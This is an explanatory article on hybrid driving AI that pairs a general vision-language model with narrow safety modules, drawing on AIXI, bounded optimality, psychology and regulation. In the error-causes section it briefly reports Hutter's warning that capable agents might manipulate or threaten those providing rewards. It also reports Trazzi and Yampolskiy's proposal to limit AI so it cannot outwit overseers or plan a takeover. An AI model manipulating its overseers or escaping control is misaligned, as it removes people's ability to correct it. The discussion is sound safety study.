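# Hybrid AI architectures that join a general reasoning system to narrow, fail-safe modules

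## What the proposal is and what it claims

In safety engineering, a hybrid AI architecture combines a general system and a narrow module in one machine. The general system is an AI that can reason about a wide, open-ended range of situations. The usual example today is a vision-language model (VLM), a large neural network that learns from images and text and can describe a scene and reason about it. The narrow module performs one defined task with defined inputs and outputs. Supporters hope that the general system will handle situations nobody foresaw, while the narrow module keeps the general system's mistakes from hurting anyone. They often liken the pair to conscious and subconscious processing in people.

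Driving is the main test case, because a single trip can call for both components within a minute or two.

### One drive

A driverless car might follow its lane down a city street for two kilometres in daylight, braking when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. It might then reach a red light where a police officer, standing in the junction, waves it through.

Following the lane and braking are routine in that engineers can specify the right outcome, measure how far the car falls short of it, and repeat the test thousands of times. They can measure the distance to the edge of the lane, for example, or the gap to the pedestrian. The right response to the officer's wave is harder to specify. The car has to distinguish the officer from other people who might wave (a worker in a reflective vest, someone greeting a friend), work out that the gesture is meant for it and not the car beside it, and apply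 the rule that an officer's signals override a traffic light.

The European Commission treats responding to law enforcement agents as part of ordinary driving. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists them with debris, road works and emergency vehicles among the things a driving system must detect and respond to.

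Rules can handle some of these encounters. Salon (2019) described a video from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, in which a car approaches a traffic light that is not working, stops, and waits for an officer's signal. According to Digital Trends, the car obeyed the officer because it had already detected that the light was out. The officer's signal therefore didn't conflict with the light. A programmer could add a second rule for when they conflict, but the list of such exceptions has no obvious end. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines much of the field's vocabulary, mentions several: an officer announcing over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a particular stop sign, unannounced road works, and an object in the lane that looks too big to drive over but is an empty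 bag.

### The stages of driving

Driving software has traditionally split the work into four stages. Sensing turns data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory, meaning the vehicle's path and speeds over that period. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. An end-to-end system instead uses one trained network to turn sensor data into a trajectory or commands.

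Even so, the stages help to locate a difficulty. When the pedestrian steps out, sensing has to detect a person, prediction has to project a walking pace, and planning has to choose braking. At the crossing, every stage can work correctly, with outputs showing a red light, a standing adult and no cross traffic, and the car will still stay stopped because none of those outputs includes the fact that this adult has authority over the light.

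A second division cuts across the stages. SAE International separates operational functions, such as steering and braking, from tactical ones, such as planning a manoeuvre, and puts both under the "dynamic driving task". Strategic choices, such as the destination, fall outside it. The European Commission's 2022 rules distinguished the two kinds of function by speed, with operational functions working in milliseconds and tactical ones in seconds. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), dropped the time constants and instead describes what each function does. Operational functions make small corrections and avoid immediate crashes, while tactical functions perceive the surroundings and decide on manoeuvres. The older wording is still useful for thinking about hybrids, because a large model that took a second to answer could be of some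 use with the officer but would be too slow for the pedestrian.

### How general is general?

General and narrow are matters of degree. A lane-keeping controller is narrower than a pedestrian detector, which has to recognise people in wheelchairs, in costume and half hidden behind vans. A robotaxi's complete driving software is broader than either but narrower than a VLM, which can also answer questions about a tax form.

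Some theorists doubt that general and narrow systems differ in kind. They think general intelligence is itself a large collection of specialised modules. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) is the best-known statement of this view, and its supporters point out that evolution built the human brain by adding parts to something like a fish's brain. Critics usually reply that general intelligence is not so easy to build up from modules, because having one for driving and another for playing the guitar makes it no easier to write one for holding a conversation. If the modular view is right, a hybrid is one more way of arranging modules, and the interesting question is which modules may overrule others.

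People also disagree about how much general intelligence driving requires. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with human-level capabilities should be able to drive a car, so driving sets a lower bound on AGI, and in his opinion a very low one. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, was then forecasting that driverless cars would join the roads over 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long.

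The converse does not follow. Brooks wrote in the same piece that a self-driving car does not need human-level general intelligence, and when a reader pressed him, he said he was unsure whether driving on any road without human help would need it. Brooks (2026) later counted driverless Waymo services in five major American cities in 2025 and smaller ones from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in two. These services keep to limited areas, so they do not affect his argument about driving anywhere, but they show that much city driving can be done with far less than human-level intelligence.

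### Where a system works, and what happens when it fails

Engineers design such a service for particular roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, which they call its operational design domain. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a particular military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. The European Commission requires a driving system to detect when conditions, including rain, snow, fog, light levels and the state of the lane markings, reach the limits of its domain, and then to stop the vehicle safely.

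The officer poses a different problem. It is daylight, the road is dry and the street lies within the service area, so the car meets every condition of its domain, but it still cannot determine what to do.

When part of a fail-safe machine fails, the machine goes to a state of acceptably low risk, as a lift does when it locks in its shaft. A fail-operational machine instead carries on with its task, perhaps at a reduced level, as an airliner does after losing one engine. For an automated car, the low-risk state is called the minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

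The definition is broad enough to cover a car that stops in its own lane, one that leaves moving traffic before stopping, and even one that returns to its depot. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous, and the wording is still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) records a suggestion to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of a draft United Nations regulation.

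Stopping also takes time. Under the European rules, the car should aim to slow at no more than 4 metres per second squared unless the failure is severe. Stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes about three and a half seconds and 24 metres, and the car must keep steering and monitoring the road throughout. A car therefore has to be fail-operational for a few seconds to be fail-safe, which is why, in one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle that loses its main electrical supply uses a backup to reach the minimal risk condition.

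The same standard treats driving and falling back to a safe stop as distinct functions, and notes that a system able to do one may be unable to do the other. If the safe stop is also the smaller job, designers might be able to assign it to a separate, smaller component.

### Three ways to join the parts

A safety module is a narrow module that can check, limit or replace another component's commands. Automatic emergency braking, already found in many ordinary cars, is one example. The driver serves as the general system, and the module brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver does not brake. SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking from its levels of driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment.

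**The checking arrangement** puts an AI system in the person's place. The general system proposes a trajectory, and a safety module accepts, alters or rejects it. If the trajectory passes too close to the pedestrian, the module brakes. At the crossing, the general system interprets the officer's wave and proposes to drive through the red light, and the module tests that proposal against the criteria its designers gave it. If it tests only for collisions, it will let the car go once the junction is clear, but if it has a rule against entering on red, it will hold the car there despite the officer's signal. The safety module makes the final decision in both cases. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a complex one before the system reaches a state from which it cannot recover.

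**The advising arrangement** reverses the roles. A narrow module drives all the time, and the general system sends it slower guidance. The module brakes for the pedestrian without waiting for the general system. As the car nears the crossing, the general system analyzes the camera images and sends advice such as "the officer is directing traffic; proceed slowly when waved". Only the narrow module issues commands, so it controls the car's final action. Its designers decide how much weight the advice carries and what the car does if the advice comes late or not at all.

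Robotaxi companies use a version of this design in which a person serves as the general system. SAE International calls it remote assistance. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, confirms, for example, that an object in the lane is an empty bag, and tells the car to continue, while the car's software does all the driving. How often a car needs this help gives some indication of how much breadth it lacks. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, expects the rate of human intervention to be the key metric for whether self-driving cars succeed.

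**The building arrangement** uses the general system only beforehand, to help prepare a narrow module. The general system might label a million street images, invent variations on the scene with the officer, or write rules for engineers to review, and the module then learns from the result. The general system is not in the car when it drives, so the module has final authority. It brakes for the pedestrian on its own. At the crossing, it does the right thing if the preparation covered officers who contradict lights. Otherwise, it can rely only on its training and its fallback.

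Real designs combine the three. A company could train a driving module with the help of a large model, have a second model advise the module while it drives, and put a safety module underneath both.

### The argument

The case for hybrids comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. A general system with limited computing makes errors that matter.
2. A narrow module can be made reliable for its task at limited cost.
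3. Joined together, the whole gains the module's reliability and keeps the general system's breadth.

Therefore a hybrid avoids the flaws of general systems without needing unlimited computing.

The first premise mentions computing because a reasoner with no limits could work through every possibility before acting. A real one has to take shortcuts to decide in time, as a car must before it reaches a junction. The European rules offer a usable threshold for which errors "matter", because they define unreasonable risk as risk greater than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The draft UN regulation would similarly require a level of safety at least equal to a competent human driver's, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The UN's vehicle forum approved that text in June 2026. Under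 the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

The second premise rests on the idea that a small job has few inputs and a clear standard of success, so engineers can test the module heavily or even prove things about it. The premise covers reliability only "for its task". A braking module that never misses an obstacle in its path is reliable in this sense, even though it does not determine how the car should respond to a police officer.

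The third premise is easiest to see with arithmetic for the checking arrangement. If the general system proposes a dangerous trajectory *e* times per hour, and the safety module lets a share *m* of those through, the car acts dangerously *e* × *m* times per hour. With invented figures of one dangerous proposal per thousand hours and one miss per thousand dangerous proposals, the car acts dangerously once in a million hours. Two fairly mediocre components together make a very good system, and neither needs more computing. The calculation is valid only if *m* is the miss rate on the dangerous proposals this general system actually makes. A miss rate from other tests can be used only if the module is no more likely to fail when the general system does.

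Under the third premise, the hybrid is reliable and also keeps the general system's breadth. Whether it keeps that breadth depends on the share of sound proposals that the module wrongly rejects. A module that rejected every proposal would let no danger through, but the car would never move. In the opening drive, the rule against entering on red takes away the ability that the general system was there to supply.

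The premise needs a different reading for each of the other two arrangements. An advising hybrid keeps its breadth only to the extent that the guidance arrives in time and the driving module can act on it. In a building hybrid, the car has as much breadth as the general system passed on before the trip began.

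## Whether limited computing makes a general system err

According to the first premise, a general system makes errors that matter because its computing is limited. We can test this by working out what a general system would do with unlimited computing, and then seeing what goes wrong when engineers impose a limit.

### An ideal agent and its cost

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a mathematical description of an ideal general agent called AIXI. In each cycle, the agent acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It starts without knowing how the world works, so it treats every computer program that could have produced its past observations as a possible description of the world. Shorter programs get more weight. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million.

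AIXI then picks the action that promises the most reward, averaged over all these candidates. The value of a policy *p* (a complete rule for acting) is

V(*p*) = Σ 2^(−length of *q*) × R(*p*, *q*)

where the sum runs over every candidate world *q*, and R(*p*, *q*) is the total future reward that the policy would collect if *q* were the real world.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. An algorithm can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but nobody running it could be sure that it had settled. Hutter therefore defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only policies that are programs of at most *l* bits and take at most *t* units of computing time per cycle. Before it starts acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the policies that provably never overestimate their future reward. In each cycle it runs all the remaining policies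 and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. A policy that runs out of time gets an estimate of zero for that cycle.

The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, so the time for one cycle grows as *t* × 2ˡ. If *l* is 100 bits, enough for about twelve characters of text, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs to try. Even if each runs for only a millionth of a second, one decision takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ seconds, roughly three million times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more bits in the same time. The search for proofs takes additional time, and Hutter expected it to take longer than all the cycles of any reasonable run.

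*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that simulating even one person's surroundings would require an *l* so large that no one could compute 2ˡ steps. It concludes that a stronger variant, which Susumu Katayama proposed in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018), would also take too long to compute. Katayama replaced AIXI's programming language with one in which every program eventually stops.

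These numbers measure how much computation one method, exhaustive search, requires. They do not imply, as is sometimes assumed, that every general system with limited computing must be badly flawed, since people drive to work every day without searching through 10³⁰ programs. Hutter himself described AIXItl as inferior to human thinking in the computing time it needs, because it searches blindly. But the numbers do imply that engineers cannot make a general system reliable just by buying enough hardware to imitate the ideal one.

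Hutter also doubted that unlimited computing would be enough for driving. He wrote that it would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to define well. His second reason applies to any machine with a body. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop for good, which leaves it too little time to learn about recharging. Hutter concluded that such a robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in capabilities, as animals have reflexes. This argument would support using something like a narrow module even if computing were unlimited.

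### The best program for a real machine

A more practical approach is to take the machine as given and look for the best program it can run. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), began with a chess program that always finds the right move eventually but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time in a tournament. They called a program bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine can run would do better on average in the same environment.

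The definition ranks whole programs by how well they do over the full range of cases. A bounded-optimal program can therefore make a bad decision in a particular case, as long as no rival program would do better overall.

The driverless car from the opening example shows how this happens. Suppose that it is travelling at 50 km/h and first sees the police officer from 107 metres before the stop line. It needs 24 metres to stop at the normal European braking limit, so it has 83 metres, or about six seconds, in which to decide whether to brake. (A real car would have slightly less, because its brakes take time to respond.) Russell and Subramanian used an example with three decision procedures, which can stand in here for three ways of planning the crossing:

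| Procedure | Time needed | Quality of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Long | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

The long procedure gives the best plan, but it finishes one second too late, so a car that started it would reach its braking point with no plan. The medium procedure is therefore the right choice. Russell and Subramanian proved the general rule that, with a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. A computer twice as fast would finish the long procedure in three and a half seconds, and the car would get the better plan from the same camera images. The drop in quality from 0.7 to 0.5 is therefore due only to limited computing.

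Deadlines on the road are rarely known in advance, since a pedestrian may step out at any moment. In Russell and Subramanian's own version of the example, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between zero and ten seconds. The medium procedure alone scores 0.25 on average, because it finishes in time in half of all cases. Running the quick procedure and then the medium one also scores 0.25 on average. These equal averages don't show a difference that is large for a safety engineer. The car has no plan at the deadline half the time with the medium procedure alone, but a fifth of the time with both.

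Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads the postal codes on letters and must finish each letter before the next arrives. It could use neural networks of different sizes, and the larger ones were slower but more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent on the same hardware. The sequence also performed better when the letters arrived at irregular intervals. From this they suggested that a limited agent should have several default behaviours "of graded sophistication", as many hybrids do. The sorting machine could drop a letter into a reject bin at once without doing harm, whereas a car that stops in traffic may cause a crash.

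Psychologists have applied the same idea to people under the name of resource rationality. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, defined the best mental shortcut, or heuristic, as the one with the highest expected value once the time and effort it takes are counted against it. They think that evolution and learning have usually found a good shortcut already, so people do not have to calculate the best one.

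A shortcut of this kind can be biased and still be the best one available. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, a talk on the subject, used the example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Someone might decide whether to play by imagining outcomes at random. Ten imagined pulls of the trigger would include no bullet about 16 per cent of the time, which is a dangerous way to reach a decision. Griffiths said that a person would need something like 51 samples to be 99.9 per cent sure of refusing. (If a single imagined bullet is enough to refuse, simple arithmetic gives 38.)

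A person can decide much faster by imagining each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much it matters. In Russian roulette, the bullet would then come to mind more often than one time in six. A few samples are enough, but the person overestimates the chance of extreme events, which Griffiths used to explain why people worry too much about sharks and plane crashes. A car that planned this way would need few simulations to account for a pedestrian at the kerb, but it would also brake for some pedestrians who would not have stepped out.

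So premise 1 is correct in that limited computing can cause errors, even in the best program the machine could run. It is less clear how many of a system's errors have this cause. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how close people come to the resource-rational ideal. When Griffiths gave his talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that people eat too much sugar and fat even though they know it is bad for them, which has little to do with too little calculation. Griffiths replied that he did not claim to explain all poor behaviour this way.

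### Errors with other causes

One way to sort a driving system's errors is to imagine that it finishes every calculation instantly, with the same sensors, training and goals. Any error that remains has a cause other than limited computing.

Missing information is the simplest case. If a van hides a pedestrian, extra computing may help the car estimate the chance that somebody is there, but it cannot reveal the person. Lieder and Griffiths separate missing information from limited computing in their equations, using one formula for a mind that knows its environment and another for a mind that knows only what it has learned from experience. Hutter gave an opposite example, in which the agent lacks only computing. An encrypted message and its public key together contain all the information the agent needs to recover the original text.

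Unfamiliar conditions are harder to classify. For example, the officer at the crossing might be on horseback, and the training images might include no mounted police. A general system with enough time could work out the answer from what it has learned about horses, uniforms and traffic, which is the main reason for having one in the car. But it could also reason to a wrong answer, and more time would not necessarily correct it.

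Errors caused by poor training data can persist however much computing a system has. If the people who labelled the training images marked construction workers in reflective vests as police officers, a larger network will learn that mistake more exactly.

More computing may make the effects of a wrong objective worse. Suppose a company trains its system to minimise journey time and forgets to penalise frightening other road users. A system that can search through more plans will find more ways to save a few seconds at their expense. Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their reward by manipulating or threatening the people who provide it. He thought that AIXI would probably not tamper directly with its own reward signal, because doing so would harm its long-term survival. AIXI has all the computing it could use, so a shortage of computing cannot be the source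 of any such problem.

A narrow module is open to most of these errors too:

| Cause of error | Would more computing help the general system? | Does a narrow module share the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited computing | Yes | Rarely, if its task is small enough to finish in time |
| Missing information | A little, through better guesses | Yes, and fully if both components use the same sensors |
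| Unfamiliar conditions | Sometimes | Yes, often more severely |
| Poor training data | Not by itself | Yes, if engineers train it; a hand-written module depends on its authors' assumptions instead |
| Wrong objective | No, and it may do harm | Yes, but engineers can check a short objective more easily |

Limited computing is the only cause of error in the table that a narrow module mostly avoids by being small. Its objective can still be wrong, but engineers have less to inspect. A braking module whose only goal is to avoid collisions is easy to check, although that goal may leave out something that matters, as in the red-light example. A narrow module usually handles unfamiliar conditions worse than the general system does. For example, a pedestrian detector that has never encountered a person in a carnival costume has no wider knowledge to fall back on.

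These causes overlap, partly because engineers use computing both to train a system and to run it. More computing in training lets a network learn from more examples, so fewer conditions are unfamiliar to it, but somebody still has to collect and label those examples. A hybrid might well avoid the errors that come from limited computing. For other errors, working "without needing unlimited computing", as the argument for hybrids concludes, is not much of an advantage, because unlimited computing would not have removed them.

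In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) argued that limited computing makes a general system safer. They proposed to restrict an AI's memory, speed and processing power to human levels or below, so that it could not outwit the people in charge of it. They considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the system could then carry a copy of Wikipedia. They also proposed to build in human biases. An AI that underestimates how long things will take (the planning fallacy) should fail if it plans a takeover, and one with a bias towards the status quo should prefer to leave things alone.

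Their list of limitations includes the possibility that no system could be generally intelligent under such heavy constraints. They also note that capping operations per second is not enough, since a machine might use more efficient algorithms than the brain does.

The proposal has another drawback for a car, because an AI with the planning fallacy would also misjudge how long it needs to clear a junction. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted a system that was safe in the sense that it could not escape human control, while a road safety engineer wants one that does not hit people. Restricting the system's computing may help keep it under control but make the car more likely to hit people.

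### Does breadth itself cost reliability?

Even if limited computing explains only some errors, a general system might be less reliable than a narrow one just because it can do so much. People who think about the future of AI disagree about this.

Those who expect general systems to take over often point to the history of electronics. Manufacturers used to design a special circuit for each product. Now they put a general-purpose processor in almost everything, including microwave ovens. Most of the processor's abilities go unused, but this doesn't make the oven less reliable. Programmers often find software easier to get right than a complicated circuit, and they can write software that monitors and corrects itself. By analogy, a general AI should drive a car at least as reliably as a narrow one, and perhaps more reliably.

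Some control-systems engineers reply that this gets the order of events wrong. Processors became standard because logic gates, the tiny switches inside them, were already cheap and extremely reliable, and current AI has no comparable component. These engineers also object that a general system would give the car far more computing than the job requires, as well as open-ended memory. A common design for driving software processes one frame of sensor data at a time and carries over only a short, fixed list of facts, such as the estimated speeds of nearby vehicles. After a crash, engineers can examine the frame and the list. With a general system, the cause might lie anywhere in a long chain of stored reasoning.

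Engineers often distrust even the simple processor. The designer of one water heater added a thermal fuse in case the processor left the heating element on. Defenders of general systems reply, correctly, that a sensible designer would fit the fuse whatever controlled the heater, so the fuse is not evidence against processors. But the example does support having a separate safety device with either kind of controller.

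A bigger weakness of the processor analogy is that the general hardware in a microwave oven runs one small program that never changes, so the oven's behaviour stays narrow. The nearest equivalent in AI is the building arrangement, in which engineers use a large model to produce a small one, then restrict the small model's inputs and stop it from learning. The success of processors is therefore poor evidence for letting an open-ended reasoner control a vehicle's brakes.

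The engineers' point about memory seems stronger than their point about spare computing. A faster machine can run every program that a slower one can, so spare computing cannot lower the reliability that is possible in principle, though it does increase the number of programs that engineers might end up with by mistake. Memory makes testing harder more directly, because each extra bit can double the number of internal states in which the car meets the same stretch of road. Twenty bits of unrestricted memory multiply that number by about a million. Engineers could record everything in memory and replay a crash exactly, which could at least partly explain the failure, but they would still have to work out which change would prevent the next crash without causing a different one.

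Measurements of current models offer some evidence that a very capable system can still be unreliable. The research organisation METR tests AI models on over a hundred software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it should succeed four times in five. If a model succeeds less often on longer tasks, its 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon. A wide gap means that the model can sometimes do long tasks but cannot be relied on for much shorter ones.

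An early estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 put its 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes. By one count, the model completed about half of the tasks that take a person between four and sixteen hours, but only a quarter of those that take two to four hours. It also failed some tasks that take less than a minute. A few failures on very short tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon while the 50% horizon stays long. Engineers try to eliminate such failures from a narrow module, which has only short, routine work to do.

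These estimates are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, because the test contained too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks, and those based on another benchmark, WeirdML, have been almost four times as long.

Time horizons also measure the length of tasks, not their variety, and none of the tasks involves driving. Because time horizons compare general models with people, they cannot show whether a narrow module would have done better. They also don't show why a model failed. To find out how much limited computing contributed, testers would have to repeat the failed tasks with more computing and change nothing else.

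## The comparison with conscious and subconscious processing

People are general systems with limited computing power, and an experienced driver can keep to a lane while planning dinner, then turn full attention to the road when an ambulance comes up behind. Supporters of hybrids treat this as a working example of their third premise, in which practised routines provide reliability and conscious thought provides breadth. Whether the example supports their case depends on how good the routines are and on whether habit or conscious thought prevails when the two conflict.

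### How practice makes a task automatic

In the 1970s the psychologists Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin divided human information processing into two kinds. Controlled processing is slow and effortful and usually deals with one item at a time, but a person can start or change it at once. Automatic processing is fast, takes little effort and handles many items in parallel, but it develops only with long practice and is hard to alter afterwards. *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention* (Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin, 1982) gives holding a telephone number in mind long enough to dial it as an example of controlled processing, and handling a fork at dinner as an example of automatic processing.

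*Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) reported an experiment in which four people practised finding letters. At the start of each trial, a participant saw four consonants to look for. Twenty displays followed, each showing two consonants for a fifth of a second, and one of the four targets appeared in half the trials. Each person's targets always came from the same half of the alphabet, and the letters to ignore came from the other half.

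Over the first 1,500 trials, the share of targets that participants found rose from just over 50 per cent to about 90 per cent, and false alarms fell from about 12 per cent to 3 per cent. After about 600 trials, participants said they no longer rehearsed the four letters and only glanced at them. When the experimenters shortened each display to 120 milliseconds, participants still found about 82 per cent of the targets. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that a deliberate search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per display to do as well.

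After 2,100 trials the researchers swapped the halves of the alphabet and told the participants so. The hit rate fell well below what it had been when the participants were beginners. They now needed about 2,100 trials to reach 90 per cent, compared with about 900 in the original training. The participants had gone back to searching deliberately, but the letters they had to ignore were the ones they had trained themselves to notice.

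Practice has this effect only if the task stays consistent. Schneider and colleagues cite a study in which a target letter in one trial might be a letter to ignore in the next. Participants took about 37 milliseconds to compare each memorised item in the first five days, and 36 milliseconds after almost a month. When each letter kept the same role, the time fell from 28 to 19 milliseconds over 30 days.

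Much of driving is consistent in this way. A car that drifts left always needs steering to the right, and a red light nearly always means stop. A police officer who waves traffic through a red light reverses the usual response, much as the experimenters did with the letters. Most drivers manage to follow the officer's signals, so a laboratory task with four participants is only a rough guide to driving. But it suggests why a very well-practised response might interfere at such a junction.

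### How attention guides habit

*Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) proposes a model of how habit and deliberate thought share control of one body. In it, a person has a large store of learned routines, or schemas. The schema for driving sets off smaller ones for steering, stopping and overtaking, which set off still smaller ones, such as changing gear. Triggering and selecting schemas doesn't require conscious thought. Each schema has a level of activation, which rises when the surroundings match the conditions for using it. Conflicting schemas suppress each other, and a schema takes control once its activation passes a threshold.

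Deliberate thought comes in through what Norman and Shallice called the supervisory attentional mechanism. It cannot select a schema directly. It can only raise or lower activation levels, which makes one routine more likely to win and another less likely. Norman and Shallice listed five kinds of task that seem to need it:

- planning or making a decision
- correcting an action that is going wrong
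- doing something new or poorly learned
- doing something dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation

Using it has a cost. It is slow, it handles one action at a time, and it makes practised movements less smooth.

In the terms used here for machines, this is an advising arrangement. Habits control behavior, and attention supplies guidance that may not be strong enough to override them. A strong enough trigger can activate a habit even while a person deliberately attends to something else, which is how Norman and Shallice explained why people's own names distract them from a task. They also described patients with frontal lobe damage who, in a card-sorting test, often keep sorting by the old rule after the tester has told them it is wrong.

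Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized a similar division between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. He classed driving on an empty road as System 1 and parking in a narrow space, for most people, as System 2. He also warned that the systems are useful fictions that do not correspond to separate parts of the brain. Engineers have since borrowed the labels for driving systems that combine a slow reasoning model with a fast network.

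### The global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised modules that work in parallel without awareness. They share a workspace that has room for only one item at a time, and the item that wins the place becomes conscious and available to all the modules. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) describes the workspace as a hub that binds signals together and spreads them.

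In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) use the example of a driver who notices that the fuel light is on. Once the light has entered the workspace, the driver can remember it, mention it to a passenger and look for a petrol station. The car has a sensor and a lamp, but nothing in it makes this information available for any purpose that comes up.

Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* reports that, according to the theory, the brain can run simple or rehearsed tasks automatically but needs awareness for tasks that no single module can handle. The mathematicians Manuel and Lenore Blum have suggested that, as someone learns to ride a bicycle, the modules involved form direct links to one another and stop using the workspace.

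The theory appeals to AI researchers partly because no component has to assign tasks to the others. According to Scientific American, working out the best division of labour among modules can take prohibitively long. Engineers can train a network to assign the tasks, but the training may stall because that network and the modules depend on each other. In a workspace, the module with the most confidence in its information shares it with the others. Because a module can be confident and wrong, the Blums added a mechanism to stop modules from overstating their confidence. Baars told the magazine that he constantly doubts whether his theory is any good, and Dehaene called the workspace "barely a theory".

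### Designs that copy the mind or the brain

In 2020 three computer scientists published a design for a general AI with two main blocks, which they named Consciousness and Subconsciousness. The Consciousness block reasons with production rules, instructions of the form "if this is true, do that". The Subconsciousness block holds narrow AI models. Both blocks work on the same seven classes of problem, including prediction, goals and attention, and both store knowledge as metagraphs, networks whose nodes can contain other networks.

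Both blocks receive outside information at the same time, and both contribute to what the system does. The Subconsciousness also sends the Consciousness material such as intuitive decisions, insights, emotions, expectations, desires, ready-made sequences of actions and suggestions about where to direct attention. A separate mechanism transfers knowledge from unconscious to conscious memory. The system learns by adding rules to one block and adding models, and better ways of training them, to the other.

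The designers' summary reports no working system or test, and it gives neither block final authority when the two disagree. Connecting the blocks would probably have been the hard part. *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach to Heterogenous AGI* (2023) still described coordinating separately built AI capabilities as an open problem, and said the parts might need to be completely redesigned before they could work together.

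Most current proposals for hybrids instead use a large neural network for the flexible part and put any explicit rules in the safety module. This seems the more sensible choice for driving, where the rules would need many exceptions.

Some AI safety researchers favour a different comparison, which divides the brain into parts that learn and parts that are largely innate. On this view, more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, begins life producing useless signals and learns to produce useful ones. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify. These circuits steer the learning parts by sending them rewards and other signals. They can also act alone, which makes sense for anything an animal must do from birth or must not get wrong even once. Mice, for instance, seem to have a brainstem circuit that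 makes them run when a dark shape expands overhead, since it could be a diving bird.

A circuit like this needs its own connection to the eyes. The mouse's cortex may learn to recognise birds, but the genes cannot specify in advance which cells will do it, so they cannot connect those cells to the escape response. The drawback of a separate connection is that the innate circuit has no access to what the mouse has learned, so a mouse might well run from a balloon.

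If this account of the brain is correct, the escape circuit is a much better model for a safety module than a habit is. It is simple, works from the start, has its own sensory input, and acts without waiting for the rest of the brain. On this account, "subconscious" is also a loose term, because a driver's habit of staying in lane is subconscious but belongs to the learning part of the brain, together with deliberate thought.

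### Driving by habit

*humans can drive cars*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes its writer's childhood puzzlement that adults, who often bumped into things and dropped them, could drive at speeds where a small steering error would take the car off the road in seconds. The main explanation was that people are more capable than the child had thought. The writer hoped the same might be true of people trying to build a safe general AI, but disclaimed any real analogy between driving and AI design in a later note.

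One commenter replied that driving works because people can turn it into a habit. In this account, System 1 is usually fast, predictable and reliable, while drivers who steer by deliberate thought react slowly at traffic lights and find driving exhausting. The commenter added that these drivers may still be safer overall because their attention never wanders. A practised driver's passive attention becomes active when something unusual happens, such as a siren or another car drifting into the lane. Texting or arguing is dangerous because it can prevent this shift in attention.

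The same commenter thought the hope for safe AI was misplaced, because programmers have to concentrate just as hard after decades of practice. A programmer with about 20 years' experience disagreed, saying they had internalised much of one programming language. Someone else compared programming to always driving in a new city. Another commenter observed that a driver can correct a car that is slightly off course with a touch of the wheel, while a single wrong bit can ruin a program.

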